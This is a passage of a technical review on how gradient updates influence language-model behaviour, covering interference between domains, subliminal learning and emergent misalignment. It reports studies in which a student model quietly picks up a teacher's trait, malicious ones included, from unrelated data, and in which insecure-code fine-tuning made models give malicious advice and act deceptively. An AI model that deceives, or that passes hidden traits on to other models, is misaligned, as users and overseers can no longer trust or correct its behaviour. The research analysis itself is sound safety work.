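To compute the gradients, Chakma and colleagues sampled 200 rollouts per problem. The median number of correct rollouts was 8 for unlearnable problems and 65 for easy ones. They selected 28 unlearnable and 38 easy problems that had at least 11 correct rollouts. When they used all the correct rollouts, the average cosine within the easy group was 2.327 times that within the unlearnable group. When they used exactly 11 per problem, the ratio fell to 1.539, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.26 to 1.88. Using 4, 6 or 8 correct rollouts per problem gave similar results.

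This is good evidence that unequal noise inflated the gap in their data. The bias was probably smaller in the original study, because Chen and colleagues sampled five times as many rollouts. At the same success rates, they would have had about 40 correct rollouts for a typical unlearnable problem and 325 for an easy one. Those counts would inflate the ratio in the invented example by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.7.

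Some real difference in gradient similarity probably remains, but matching does not prove it. Equal numbers of rollouts give equal bias only if the gradients are equally noisy relative to their true length. If σ² were 40 for unlearnable problems and 20 for easy ones, with everything else as in the invented example, the measured cosines would differ by a factor of 1.6 at 11 rollouts each, even if the true cosines were identical. Matching also excluded 43 of the 71 unlearnable problems in the gradient analysis, the ones the model solved least often. Comparing each problem's gradient with a second estimate from fresh rollouts would address the concern about noise.

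Hard problems learn slowly partly because their initial success rate is low, which would slow them even without any difference in gradient direction. For a given gap between the kernels of correct and wrong responses, expected reward changes in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the success probability. The median counts correspond to success rates of 4% for hard problems and 32.5% for easy ones, which give p(1 − p) values of 0.038 and 0.219. From this factor alone, easy problems should improve nearly six times as fast as hard ones. In the experiment, they improved nine times as fast.

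Hard problems also contribute to fewer updates, because a group in which every rollout fails gives GRPO no learning signal. Unlearnable problems contributed to an average of 2.1 updates per run, compared with 3.1 for learnable problems and 5.3 for easy ones. But 22% of the unlearnable problems contributed at least as often as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly, for reasons that Chakma and colleagues do not identify.

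### Rollouts of the same prompt

Responses to the same prompt usually share a topic and many of their words, which could make their gradients more similar than those of responses to different prompts. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *BPPO*, found that this depends on whether both responses are correct. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school maths problems, and kept only the largest entries of each response's gradient, varying the number kept from 10 to 100,000. They then divided the average cosine similarity for each kind of pair by the average for responses to different prompts.

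Pairs of correct responses and pairs of incorrect responses both had ratios well above 1. Pairs of one correct and one incorrect response had low, negative ratios. The results were similar at three sampling temperatures.

If the gradients are plain scores, these signs are expected because the score averages to zero. As shown earlier for interference between correct and incorrect rollouts, the zero average keeps the average kernel between a correct and an incorrect response at or below zero. For two correct or two incorrect responses, the average kernel is the squared length of that group's average score, so it cannot be negative. If each gradient were also multiplied by its advantage, the mixed pairs would change sign, and negative values would mean that the reward and the penalty work against each other.

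The ratios do not measure how similar the gradients are in absolute terms. A cosine of 0.05 is ten times 0.005, but both are small. Keeping only the largest entries also changes the comparison, because an entry contributes to the inner product only if it is among the largest for both responses.

Zhao and colleagues used the result to speed up training. Their method, Binary Prefix Policy Optimization (BPPO), computes advantages from the whole group but updates only on the first part of the shortest correct response and the first part of the shortest incorrect one. With groups of 16, accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 76.6% for GRPO, and training was almost six times as fast. This suggests that many rollouts in a group are redundant, but it doesn't show that similar gradients are the reason. BPPO also includes pairs from more prompts in each update, which could make up for using fewer rollouts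 per prompt.

The experiments on which pair to keep are more informative about influence between prompts. These runs updated on full responses:

| Correct response kept | Incorrect response kept | Accuracy | Mean response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 76.8% | 248 |
| Shortest | Shortest | 76.6% | 159 |
| Longest | Longest | 75.5% | 297 |
| Longest | Shortest | 74.5% | 493 |
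| Shortest | Longest | 39.8% | 117 |

If every prompt's update rewards a short response and penalises a long one, the effects on length can add up, even though the solutions differ from prompt to prompt. In the last row, the model's answers became so short that accuracy fell by almost half. Rewarding long responses and penalising short ones instead made responses about four times as long. Prompts thus seem to influence one another strongly when their gradients share a direction, even if the gradients have little else in common.

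### Maths and question answering

Interference between domains can be large even when the overall cosine is small. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with GRPO on four domains, one after another, and finished with a short return to maths. The table gives benchmark scores out of 100:

| Latest training stage | Maths | Code | Question answering | Creative writing |
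|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 29.6 | 60.6 | 82.4 |
| Code | 59.6 | 52.7 | 60.9 | 82.4 |
| Maths | 66.5 | 50.7 | 60.5 | 81.4 |
| Question answering | 59.9 | 51.0 | 62.3 | 81.8 |
| Creative writing | 57.7 | 50.5 | 62.3 | 86.5 |
| Maths again | 66.0 | 51.1 | 62.5 | 86.0 |

Training on code raised the maths score by 16 points, and later training on question answering lowered it by almost 7. In a separate run that mixed all four domains, the cosine between the full maths and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero throughout.

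The interference seemed to depend on the order of training. When Ding and colleagues trained on question answering first and maths second, the question-answering score fell only from 63.3 to 63.0. The asymmetry is smaller relative to the earlier gains, because training on question answering had raised that score by just 2.7 points. Maths training undid about 12% of that gain, while question-answering training undid 28% of the gain in maths.

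The researchers also looked for interference inside the network. When they trained a separate model on each domain, 77% to 89% of the parameters changed by less than 10⁻⁷, and the most strongly changed neurons overlapped little between domains. But maths and question answering mostly activated the same neurons. The overlap between their most active neurons (the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union) was 0.515, compared with less than 0.19 for the most changed ones. Where both domains strongly changed the same neurons, the changes tended to oppose each other in layers 3 to 6 and to agree in layers 14 to 21.

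To test whether such neurons cause the loss in maths accuracy, Ding and colleagues undid the changes that question-answering training had made to some of them. They chose neurons that both domains activate and that question-answering training had changed strongly, in the opposite direction to maths training. Undoing the changes in 1.3% of the neurons recovered 20% of the lost maths accuracy, while undoing them in the same number of random neurons recovered none. A larger selection, limited to 9.8% and including attention weights, recovered 57%. The question-answering score fell by only 0.13 points.

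This is better evidence than a cosine because it intervenes on the model, but it does not show that opposing changes specifically are the cause. Choosing neurons by shared activation alone worked just as well at the smaller budget, as long as the researchers kept the same number of neurons in each layer. The results also come from single training runs. In a second model family, the maths score fell by only 0.6 points after training on question answering, which could be chance.

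### How a near-zero cosine can hide interference

One explanation is that the cosine and the drop come from different runs. When training mixes the domains, maths updates can repair damage as it occurs, but when training covers the domains one after another, the damage remains until maths training resumes. The two runs also reach different parameters, where the kernels may differ.

A cosine that looks like zero on a graph may still matter. Two random vectors with four billion independent entries typically have a cosine of about 0.00002, so a value of 0.001 would be far larger than expected by chance, though this comparison is rough because real gradients have correlated entries. If each step consistently lowered maths accuracy by 0.0002, nobody would notice the effect of one step, but 300 steps would lower accuracy by 6 percentage points. The noise bias makes such effects even harder to see,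 and it also affects the very small cosines between tasks in the previous section.

Effects in different parts of the network can also cancel when added together. Ding and colleagues found that the cosine between the maths and question-answering gradients was consistently negative in some attention and feed-forward modules and positive in others, although most of these cosines were also small. Under plain gradient ascent, if one module contributes +5 to the inner product and another contributes −5, the first-order effect on maths is zero. Adam can change this total by rescaling the modules differently. If it halves the first contribution and leaves the second unchanged, the total becomes −2.5.

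Ding and colleagues' own explanation is curvature. If later training moves the parameters by δ, the maths loss L changes by

ΔL = ∇L · δ + ½ δᵀH̄δ

where H̄ is a weighted average of the loss's Hessian along the straight line between the old and new parameters. After thorough training on maths, ∇L should be close to zero, so the first term is small whatever the direction of δ. Sampled maths gradients would then be mostly noise, which also gives cosines near zero. The second term can still be large.

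For example, suppose the maths loss is 50a² + ½b² and maths training has reached the minimum, a = b = 0. Later training then moves the parameters to a = 0.1 and b = 1. The gradient at the start is zero, but the loss rises by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The change in a accounts for about 1% of the squared length of the move but half of the rise in loss, so undoing it alone would halve the rise. This could explain why undoing a small part of an update restores much of the lost accuracy.

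The measurements partly support this explanation. At the end of the maths stage, the maths loss curved 4.5 times as strongly along the changes that Ding and colleagues undid as along random changes spread over the same layers. But by the end of the question-answering stage, the curvature along the undone changes was negative. The formula uses the average curvature over the whole path, which they leave to future work, so we don't know how much of the damage curvature explains.

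If curvature explains most of it, the influence formula is still correct for each small step. As the parameters move away from the maths optimum, the maths gradient grows, and further steps in the same direction worsen maths performance to first order. Measuring the cosine only at the start would miss this change.

### Training on measured relations

Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe another kind of cancellation in *Harmony in Diversity*. They take the inner products between one prompt's gradient and those of the other prompts in a batch, and sum the positive and negative terms separately. In their tests on five domains, both sums were sizeable but nearly equal in magnitude, so the total was close to zero. They infer that helpful and harmful influences coexist, and that methods that suppress interaction between domains lose the helpful influences too.

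Large positive and negative sums are not enough to show that two domains are systematically related. Kernels average to zero over the model's own responses, so a batch will contain both signs even without such a relation. If the inner products were normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the positive and negative parts would each average about 0.4 per pair. To show a systematic relation, we would have to see the same pairs of prompts keep the same sign with fresh rollouts.

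Their method, Multi-domain Contrastive Policy Optimization (MCPO), works with smaller units than prompts. It splits each response into segments at tokens where the model is especially uncertain, and computes the inner product κ between the gradients of pairs of segments from different prompts. For each segment, it keeps the others with the most positive and most negative values of κ. It then adds a contrastive loss to GRPO:

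loss = −log (Σ_positive exp(κ/τ) / Σ_all exp(κ/τ))

The constant τ controls how strongly the largest values dominate, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the kept segments. Since κ depends on the parameters, reducing this loss changes the model so that the helpful pairs have larger kernels relative to the harmful ones. One version of the loss compares segments from different domains, and another compares segments from different prompts in the same domain.

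Yu and colleagues report that MCPO scored on average 3.17 points higher than methods designed to reduce interaction between domains, and 1.05 points higher than training on each domain separately. Separate training avoids interference between domains, so the second result suggests that training on one domain can improve performance on others.

This is encouraging but indirect evidence for the kernel account. The sign of κ correctly predicts the first-order effect of one segment's update on the other, but the benchmark gains come after many steps with an additional loss, which could improve training in other ways. A more direct test would be to shuffle the signs of the pairs and change nothing else. If the kernels matter, most of the gain should then disappear.

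Ding and colleagues got a similar benefit without using gradient similarities. Their short return to maths raised the average score over the four domains to 66.4, compared with 65.6 for mixing the domains from the start and 65.8 for a short return to all four. They only needed to know which benchmark score had fallen to choose which domain to revisit.

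## Behaviour that changes without being trained on

Training a model on one kind of text sometimes changes its behaviour on text that seems unrelated. Nearly all the evidence comes from supervised training, either on supplied responses or on another network's outputs. The exceptions are one comparison with GRPO and some results from DPO.

### Answers to the wrong question

Ren and Sutherland found that during supervised fine-tuning, learning the answer to one question also raises the likelihood of answers that belong to other questions. They hypothesize that this explains one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers question A with phrases or facts from its training answer to question B.

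The output-layer proxy shows how this could happen. Suppose we train a model to answer "Who discovered radium?" with "Marie Curie", and look at the token "Marie" after "Who discovered penicillin?". Suppose also that "Marie" has probability 0.5 after the radium question and 0.02 after the penicillin question, that the two questions' features have an inner product of 0.9, and that the questions share no other likely names. The kernel is then about 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.44. With η = 0.1, the log-probability of "Marie" after the penicillin question rises by about 0.044, while the log-probabilities of the other names after that question fall by about 0.001 each.

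That step raises the probability of the wrong name only from 0.02 to about 0.021. But fine-tuning takes many steps, and if the model doesn't strongly favour one answer about penicillin, the wrong name needs a smaller gain to become the most likely one. The formula therefore makes the proposal plausible. To confirm it, researchers would have to show that the false facts in a model's answers come from the training answers with the largest kernels.

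Ren and Sutherland also discuss models that keep repeating simple phrases. In Ren's example, a model kept thanking the user and wishing them a good day after DPO. Ren attributes this to the squeezing effect, which moves probability to tokens that are already likely. The most likely tokens gained log-probability even in contexts far from the training pairs, such as a question followed by a random response.

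### Forgetting as influence on earlier abilities

If the observed pair represents something the model could already do, a negative first-order effect is a small amount of forgetting. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, used this idea to compare GRPO with supervised fine-tuning. They taught models that read both images and text to solve jigsaw puzzles of nine shuffled pieces, which the models could not do at all beforehand. They then tested older skills, such as finding a described object in a picture. The table gives the results for a 3-billion-parameter model:

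| Training | Puzzles solved | Objects located |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 88.8% |
| GRPO | 66% | 88.4% |
| Supervised, answers only | 53% | 6.1% |
| Supervised, reasoning written by GPT-4o | 70% | 74.2% |
| Supervised, correct responses from the GRPO model | 70% | 84.6% |

The last row suggests that the source of the responses matters more than the training algorithm. The three supervised runs used the same settings apart from the number of steps, and the model forgot least when it trained on responses from a GRPO-trained copy of itself. Fine-tuning worked about as well when the researchers took the model's own reasoning after a short GRPO run and paired it with the correct answers, even though the model's accuracy on the puzzles was still below 5%.

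Some of the forgetting was a change of format. After training on answers alone, the model often replied to object-finding questions with a bare list of numbers, like a puzzle solution, instead of labelled coordinates, so it may still have been able to find the objects.

To explain the differences, Zhang and colleagues prove that one-step influence is symmetric to first order. For plain gradient steps, this is the symmetry of K. They then argue that the model's own puzzle responses have low perplexity, meaning that the original model already assigns them fairly high probability, and that earlier training on older knowledge must have raised this probability. By symmetry, they conclude, training on these responses should support the older knowledge.

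The argument compares steps taken at different times, but the symmetry holds only when both are taken at the same parameters. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the empirical neural tangent kernel stays roughly stable. As evidence, they estimate a lower bound on its norm and find that the bound settles after a few dozen steps of fine-tuning. But this doesn't show how the kernel changed since the original training, and the kernel can change direction while its norm stays stable. K can also drift because the residuals change.

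Even if the kernel is constant, training on a low-perplexity response can harm some older skills. Suppose earlier training on one text raised the log-probability of a puzzle response by 5, and training on another text lowered it by 1. The response is now more likely than before, but training on it would raise the log-probability of the first text and lower that of the second.

Another, simpler explanation that does not use symmetry is that likely tokens have small residuals, so their score vectors are short and they have little influence, helpful or harmful.

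Zhang and colleagues also measured the direction of influence more directly, by tracking the perplexity of text representing older knowledge. It rose steadily while the models trained on GPT-4o's reasoning. When they trained on responses from the GRPO model, it fell in the 3-billion-parameter model and stayed low in a 7-billion-parameter one. The size of the kernel alone could not have predicted this, because in the smaller model GPT-4o's reasoning generally had the lower estimated bound but caused more forgetting.

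Changing the data removed only part of the gap between the methods. In the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy at locating objects fell from 90.0% to 81.4% after supervised training on the GRPO model's responses, but only to 89.4% after GRPO. GRPO used a tenth of the learning rate of supervised training and a penalty for drifting from the original model. Either difference could account for the remaining gap.

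### The subliminal-learning theorem

Besides causing forgetting, training on unrelated text can give a model a new trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write number sequences. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the numbers, and the student also came to prefer owls. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with cats and a 7-billion-parameter model. The student named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers before training and 91.1% afterwards. When the numbers came from a teacher without the preference, the rate after training was 2.9%.

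Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain such results. We can derive a version for sampled text from the zero average of the score. Let the teacher and student start from the same parameters, and let training move the teacher by a small vector d. A response with score g under the original model then becomes more likely by a factor of about 1 + g · d. The student takes a supervised step on responses sampled from the teacher, so its expected step is η times the average score over those responses. Under the original model that average is zero, so only the teacher's change contributes:

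E_teacher[g] ≈ E_original[g (g · d)] = F d

Here F is the Fisher information matrix for the prompts in use. The inner product of the student's expected step with the teacher's is

(ηF d) · d = η E_original[(g · d)²] ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so to first order the student cannot move away from the teacher on average, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher's move was a small gradient step that lowered some loss, the student's step cannot raise that loss to first order, even if the student's data has no visible connection to the loss.

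The theorem holds only if the two models start from the same parameters, the teacher's parameters change only slightly, and the student takes one small step of plain gradient descent. Adam's preconditioner can break the guarantee. Filtering the teacher's responses can also break it, because the remaining responses no longer follow the teacher's distribution. The theorem also allows the inner product to be zero, so it doesn't imply that any trait will transfer.

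The derivation extends to on-policy distillation, a kind of reinforcement learning in which the student generates the responses and the advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. At the shared starting point, this difference is about g · d, so the expected step is again ηF d.

Zhang and Chen (2026) show in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that the strength of transfer can vary widely between models. They trained small teacher networks to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes. The students started from their teachers' initial parameters but imitated the teachers' outputs only on handwritten digits. Convolutional students, a standard type of image network, picked up essentially none of the confusion. In a narrow, fully connected network, the student's rate of confusion was 41% of the teacher's, and in a model of a quantum circuit it was 95%. In a separate experiment,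 students imitated extra outputs on random inputs, and transfer weakened once the teacher had moved far from the shared initial parameters, as we would expect of a first-order result.

### A kernel account over many steps

Li and colleagues apply the influence formula to an experiment with handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and several extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher's training uses only the digit outputs. The student is then trained to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, without any digit images or labels.

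Let M be the matrix of inner products between the gradients of the digit logits on a real image and the gradients of the extra outputs on a noise image. If the teacher takes one step on the real image, with residual r and learning rate η_T, its extra outputs on the noise image change by η_T Mᵀr. When the student imitates this change under a squared-error loss, its digit logits on the real image change by ηη_T M Mᵀr. The log-probability of the correct label therefore changes by

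Δ log π ≈ ηη_T rᵀM Mᵀr = ηη_T ‖Mᵀr‖² ≥ 0

The influence passes from the digit outputs to the extra outputs and back through the same kernel, so its sign cancels.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting parameters as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different starting parameters | 9.5% |
| Same start, only the shared layers trained | 73.1% |
| Same start, only the extra output layer trained | 8.4% |

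These results support the main predictions that transfer needs a shared starting point and works through the layers that both sets of outputs use. Over many steps, however, the formula gains two more terms, one for changes in the gradients and one for the influence of the teacher's other training images. Li and colleagues treat both as noise that averages out, which is plausible, but they do not prove it.

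In a similar experiment, Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured the alignment throughout training in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The gradient for imitating the extra outputs and the gradient for classifying digits had an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075, but their inner product was positive on 78% of steps. The students classified digits with an average accuracy of 55%. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that helped classification, accuracy fell to chance level (10%), but the students imitated the extra outputs as well as before.

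This shows that a tiny cosine can matter over many steps. But the intervention removed helpful components and left harmful ones. The classification loss rose, so some of the fall in accuracy may come from the harmful components. Removing both kinds of component would give a fairer estimate of how much the alignment contributes.

In language models, Li and colleagues varied the prompts given to the teacher model that preferred cats. The student chose cats in 90.8% of answers after training on number sequences, 63.1% after random gibberish and 34.3% after medical questions. Li and colleagues argue that less structured text uses more of the network's features and so overlaps with more of its other behaviour. The result fits this view, but the kinds of text also differ in how freely the teacher can vary its responses. If a medical question has only one good answer, the teacher's preference can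 have little effect on its response.

### The steering-vector account

The derivations above assume that training changed the teacher's parameters. In most language-model experiments, the teacher is the original model with an extra instruction in its prompt, so its parameters have not changed. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that covers this case. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a network's activations, the intermediate values it computes, to change its behaviour. They propose that the instruction acts mainly like a steering vector and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's text.

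Blank and colleagues estimated the teacher's vector by averaging the change in activations when the instruction replaced a neutral one. Fine-tuning moved the student's activations in a similar direction. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, almost none of the trait transferred. Undoing the student's shift along its own learned vector removed more than half of the trait, so they don't claim that a single vector explains the whole effect.

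The account also helps predict which traits transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the teacher's vector to the original model did not make it name the animal, and students did not acquire those preferences either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests a different reason why transfer varies between animals. It treats the teacher as a nearly random network, whose irregular loss landscape makes some traits easier to recover than others.

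The steering-vector account and the theorem are compatible. Adding a vector to the activations has the same effect as changing a bias, a parameter that the network adds at that point. If the vector is small, it can replace d in the derivation, and the student's expected gradient at that point cannot point against it. Blank and colleagues did find that the gradients had a small but consistent component along the teacher's vector. But the student must produce the shift by changing its existing weights, and whether it succeeds depends on the optimizer.

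The results of Blank and colleagues seem to conflict with the theorem, which assumes plain gradient descent. In their experiments, language models acquired the trait with Adam but not with plain gradient descent, even when the training loss became similarly low. The models also acquired it only with LoRA, not when all parameters were trained.

The theorem allows an effect too small to notice, so the conflict is weaker than it looks. A few LoRA parameters had very large gradients, which dominated the updates made without Adam. When the researchers froze the 10% of parameters that Adam scales down most and used the same learning rate for the rest, the trait transferred without Adam. The large gradients seem to have masked the useful signal in the other parameters.

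The optimizer result is also disputed. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in small networks after a single plain gradient step. Nief and colleagues obtained it in language models by tuning plain gradient descent, according to Blank and colleagues, who could not reproduce that result.

In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested first-order predictions in language models more directly. For each of 1,000 training samples, they predicted how far one step would move the student towards the trait, then took the step and measured the movement. They report that the predicted and measured movements matched closely. Both correlated only weakly (about 0.05 to 0.27) with the sample's preference gap, which is how much more likely the teacher's instruction makes that response.

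Over 200 steps, the correlation between the gap and the student's total movement was 0.77 to 0.85. Liu and colleagues see this as a weak signal building up over time. But the second analysis compared the averages of ten groups of samples, and averaging removes noise, which raises correlations even if nothing builds up. Their intervention in a version of the experiment with a malicious teacher is stronger evidence. Penalising movement along the measured direction cut the student's rate of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%.

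### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful response makes a model misbehave broadly. In the original experiments (Betley et al., 2025), models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Training on secure code did not have this effect.

If the first-order formula explains the difference, insecure code should have larger kernels with the harmful answers than secure code does. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Follow the Gradient* by comparing the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of harmful answers from models already fine-tuned on the insecure code. They then calculated how often a random insecure example had a higher similarity to the harmful answers than a random secure one, which would be 0.5 by chance.

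| Model | Before fine-tuning on insecure code | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

After fine-tuning, the gradients of insecure code align more closely with those of the harmful answers than the gradients of secure code do, and the difference is large in the Mistral model. But the misbehaviour would not have been predictable from the starting model's kernels. Before fine-tuning, the difference was slight in Qwen, and in Mistral secure code had the higher similarity more often.

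This doesn't show that the formula fails at each step, because the total effect depends on the kernels throughout training, which may have changed. The final kernels also don't show what caused the misbehaviour. They predict the effect of one more step on insecure code, and fine-tuning may have produced both the alignment and the harmful answers. Measuring the same similarities at checkpoints during training would show whether the alignment appears before the misbehaviour.

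The measure has other limits. Reddy and colleagues used compressed gradients from only the last four transformer blocks, so influence through earlier layers is missing. The score also compares only the order of the similarities, so it could equal 1 even if all the inner products were negative, as long as those for insecure code were less negative. It also depends on which harmful answers are used. With the fine-tuned Qwen model, the score fell from 0.604 to 0.247 when the answers came from Mistral instead. A comparison with harmless answers from the same model would help show whether the alignment is specific to harm.

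*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) proposes that emergent misalignment occurs because the training prompts and unrelated test prompts already share part of the model's activation space, so a change learned on the first group carries over to the second. After narrow LoRA fine-tuning, the activations of both groups shifted in similar directions. The shifts tended to be more similar for test prompts whose final-token activations had overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. The original activations also predicted 20% to 50% of the variation across questions in how well-behaved the fine-tuned model's answers were.

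The two explanations are compatible, because feature similarity is one factor of the kernel in the output-layer proxy. Zhang and colleagues measured something close to this factor. The factor can explain why training affects a prompt at all, but which answers become more likely also depends on the residuals, and so on the responses in the training data. Zhang and colleagues' evidence is correlational, and an experiment that reduced the feature overlap before fine-tuning would better test whether it causes the behaviour to spread.

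Some emergent misalignment may also be forgetting. Zhang and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning can erase part of a model's safety training and bring back earlier habits. On the two larger sets of questions, the harmlessness of the fine-tuned model's answers had an average correlation of about 0.3 with the harmlessness of answers from the model before any safety training. When they fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, the most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some.

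## Tracing a learned behaviour back to particular updates

The influence formula predicts how one update will change a response's log-probability. After training, people often want to work in the other direction and find which rollouts caused a behaviour the model has learned. Estimating how much each training example contributed to a behaviour is called training-data attribution.

### Adding up the one-step effects

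Over a whole run, the one-step estimates add up to the approximate change in an observed log-probability:

log π_end(y′ | x′) − log π_start(y′ | x′) ≈ Σₛ (ηₛ/N) Σₖ Aₖ gₖ · g′

The outer sum runs over steps and the inner one over the N rollouts in each step, with both scores computed at that step's parameters. A rollout's estimated contribution is its term, ηAK/N, summed over the steps that use it. For example, suppose three steps with η = 0.01 use one rollout each, with advantages of 1.73, −0.58 and 1 and kernels of 10, 5 and −4. The contributions are 0.173, −0.029 and −0.040, so the observed log-probability rises by about 0.104.

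*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced this sum for supervised learning and called the method TracIn. It traces the loss on a test example instead of a log-probability. In the ideal version, each step uses a single training example, and that example's contribution is the measured change in the test loss, so the contributions add up exactly to the total change. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls this setting unrealistic, because training on one example at a time would be far too slow. When a step uses many examples, there is no obvious way to divide the measured change among them. The first-order formula avoids this problem because it is a sum over examples. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the predicted and measured changes at each step had a correlation of 0.978.

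Computing the full sum requires the parameters at every step. An approximation that takes less compute uses only saved checkpoints and computes the inner product for every training example at each one, so it misses any changes in the kernel between checkpoints. Late checkpoints add little to the sum because the gradients have become small.

Pruthi and colleagues also tested whether TracIn could find mislabelled images. They mislabelled 10% of the images in a training set and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for two older methods. But an example's kernel with itself is the squared length of its gradient, so this test mainly shows that mislabelled images have large gradients. It provides little evidence about whether TracIn finds the training examples that influenced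 the loss on a different example.

### Influence functions

One of the older methods, influence functions, estimates what would happen if we removed an example and trained the model again. Suppose training has minimised the average loss over n examples. Removing example i leaves a gradient of −(1/n)∇ℓᵢ at the old minimum, so the new minimum is about (1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ away, where H is the Hessian of the average loss. The loss ℓ′ on a test example then changes by

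Δℓ′ ≈ (1/n) ∇ℓ′ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Influence functions and TracIn can disagree even when both are computed exactly. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, starts at θ = 0 and trains on two copies of an example with loss ½(θ − 1)². It ends at θ = 1 with or without the second copy, so removing one copy has no effect, and its influence function is zero. TracIn instead divides the whole fall in loss, from ½ to 0, between the copies. Both results are correct, but TracIn's is probably more useful for finding where a behaviour came from, while the influence function is more useful for deciding whether to delete one example.

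Influence functions are hard to apply to large language models because training usually stops well before a minimum, and H, like the Fisher matrix, is too large to store. In reinforcement learning, there is also no fixed dataset to minimise the loss on.

### Cosines and sketches

TracIn gives high scores to examples with large losses, because their gradients are long. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, argue that it therefore overlooks examples the model learned easily. They trained a classifier to tell frogs from airplanes, with 150 handwritten zeros added to the airplane class. Standard methods failed to rank these zeros as influential for test images of digits. Dividing each gradient by its length improved every method they tried, by up to 25 times on a measure of ranking quality. With this change, TracIn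 adds up cosine similarities between gradients and is called gradient aggregated similarity (GAS).

In reinforcement learning, this normalization also removes the size of the advantage, because the cosine between A g and g′ depends on A only through its sign. A rollout with an advantage of 0.1 can score as high as one with an advantage of 2, and the scores no longer add up to the predicted change. Noise in the gradients also pulls the cosines towards zero, as it does in comparisons between prompts.

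Storing the gradients is another problem, because one gradient of a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes about 6 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, and 16,000 rollouts would need almost 100 terabytes. Sketching compresses each gradient with a random projection that roughly preserves lengths and therefore inner products. One simple sketch randomly assigns each entry to one of D buckets, flips its sign with probability one half, and adds up each bucket. The typical error in a cosine is about 1/√D. With 65,536 buckets the error is 0.004, and 16,000 sketches fit into about 4 gigabytes. With 128 buckets the error is 0.09, which is larger than many of the cosines in earlier sections.

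Some researchers save memory by computing influence scores from only a few layers. Schioppa (2024), in *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, found that this distorts the scores considerably and advised against it.

Exact inner products can also be computed without building the full gradients. For a linear layer, each pair of tokens contributes the inner product of the layer's inputs at those two tokens, multiplied by the inner product of the gradients at its outputs. This is the output-layer proxy's formula applied to every layer. *dattri-LLM* uses this method when it needs fewer computing resources, and can record gradients from an existing reinforcement learning program without changes to the training loop. *dattri-LLM* reports running several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four GPUs.

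### Effects on later rollouts

In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised learning, an update can change the remaining training data, because the updated model generates the next rollouts. Suppose 1% of rollouts show some behaviour, and an update on one lucky, well-rewarded rollout raises this to 2%. Among the next 100 rollouts, two will show the behaviour on average instead of one, and the training will reward those too. A sum of direct effects credits that first rollout only with the rise from 1% to 2%, although half of the next examples would not exist without it.

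*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by attributing one training round at a time. Each PPO round collects a fixed set of rollouts and then trains on it, so the data do not depend on the updates made in that round. The paper scores each record by the inner product of its training gradient with the gradient of a target. The target can be the log-probability of one action, which gives the influence formula, or an estimate of expected reward.

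Hu and colleagues followed how a model learned to slow down behind another car in a driving simulation. Early on, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential ones came mostly from situations similar to the target. This fits the kernel account, in which an update transfers selectively only once the network represents different situations differently. But scores for single rounds leave out a record's effects on later rounds. Hu and colleagues also say that their method lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation.

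Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, estimate these later effects. They define a sample's influence as the change in the final model if we remove the sample from one step and repeat all later training, including the sampling. The removal displaces the parameters by a small vector Δ, and each later step changes Δ in two ways:

- The optimization effect arises because later samples have slightly different gradients at the displaced parameters. To first order, it multiplies Δ by I − ηH, where H is the Hessian of the later batch's loss.
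- The sampling effect arises because the displaced model generates different rollouts. A rollout with score g becomes more likely by a factor of about 1 + g · Δ. For a plain policy-gradient step, this adds about ηA (g · Δ) g to Δ.

Working backwards from the end of training, one pass gives the scores of all samples. To test the method, the researchers removed sets of samples from two consecutive rounds of training on simulated walking tasks, and retrained with new rollouts. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects:

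| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
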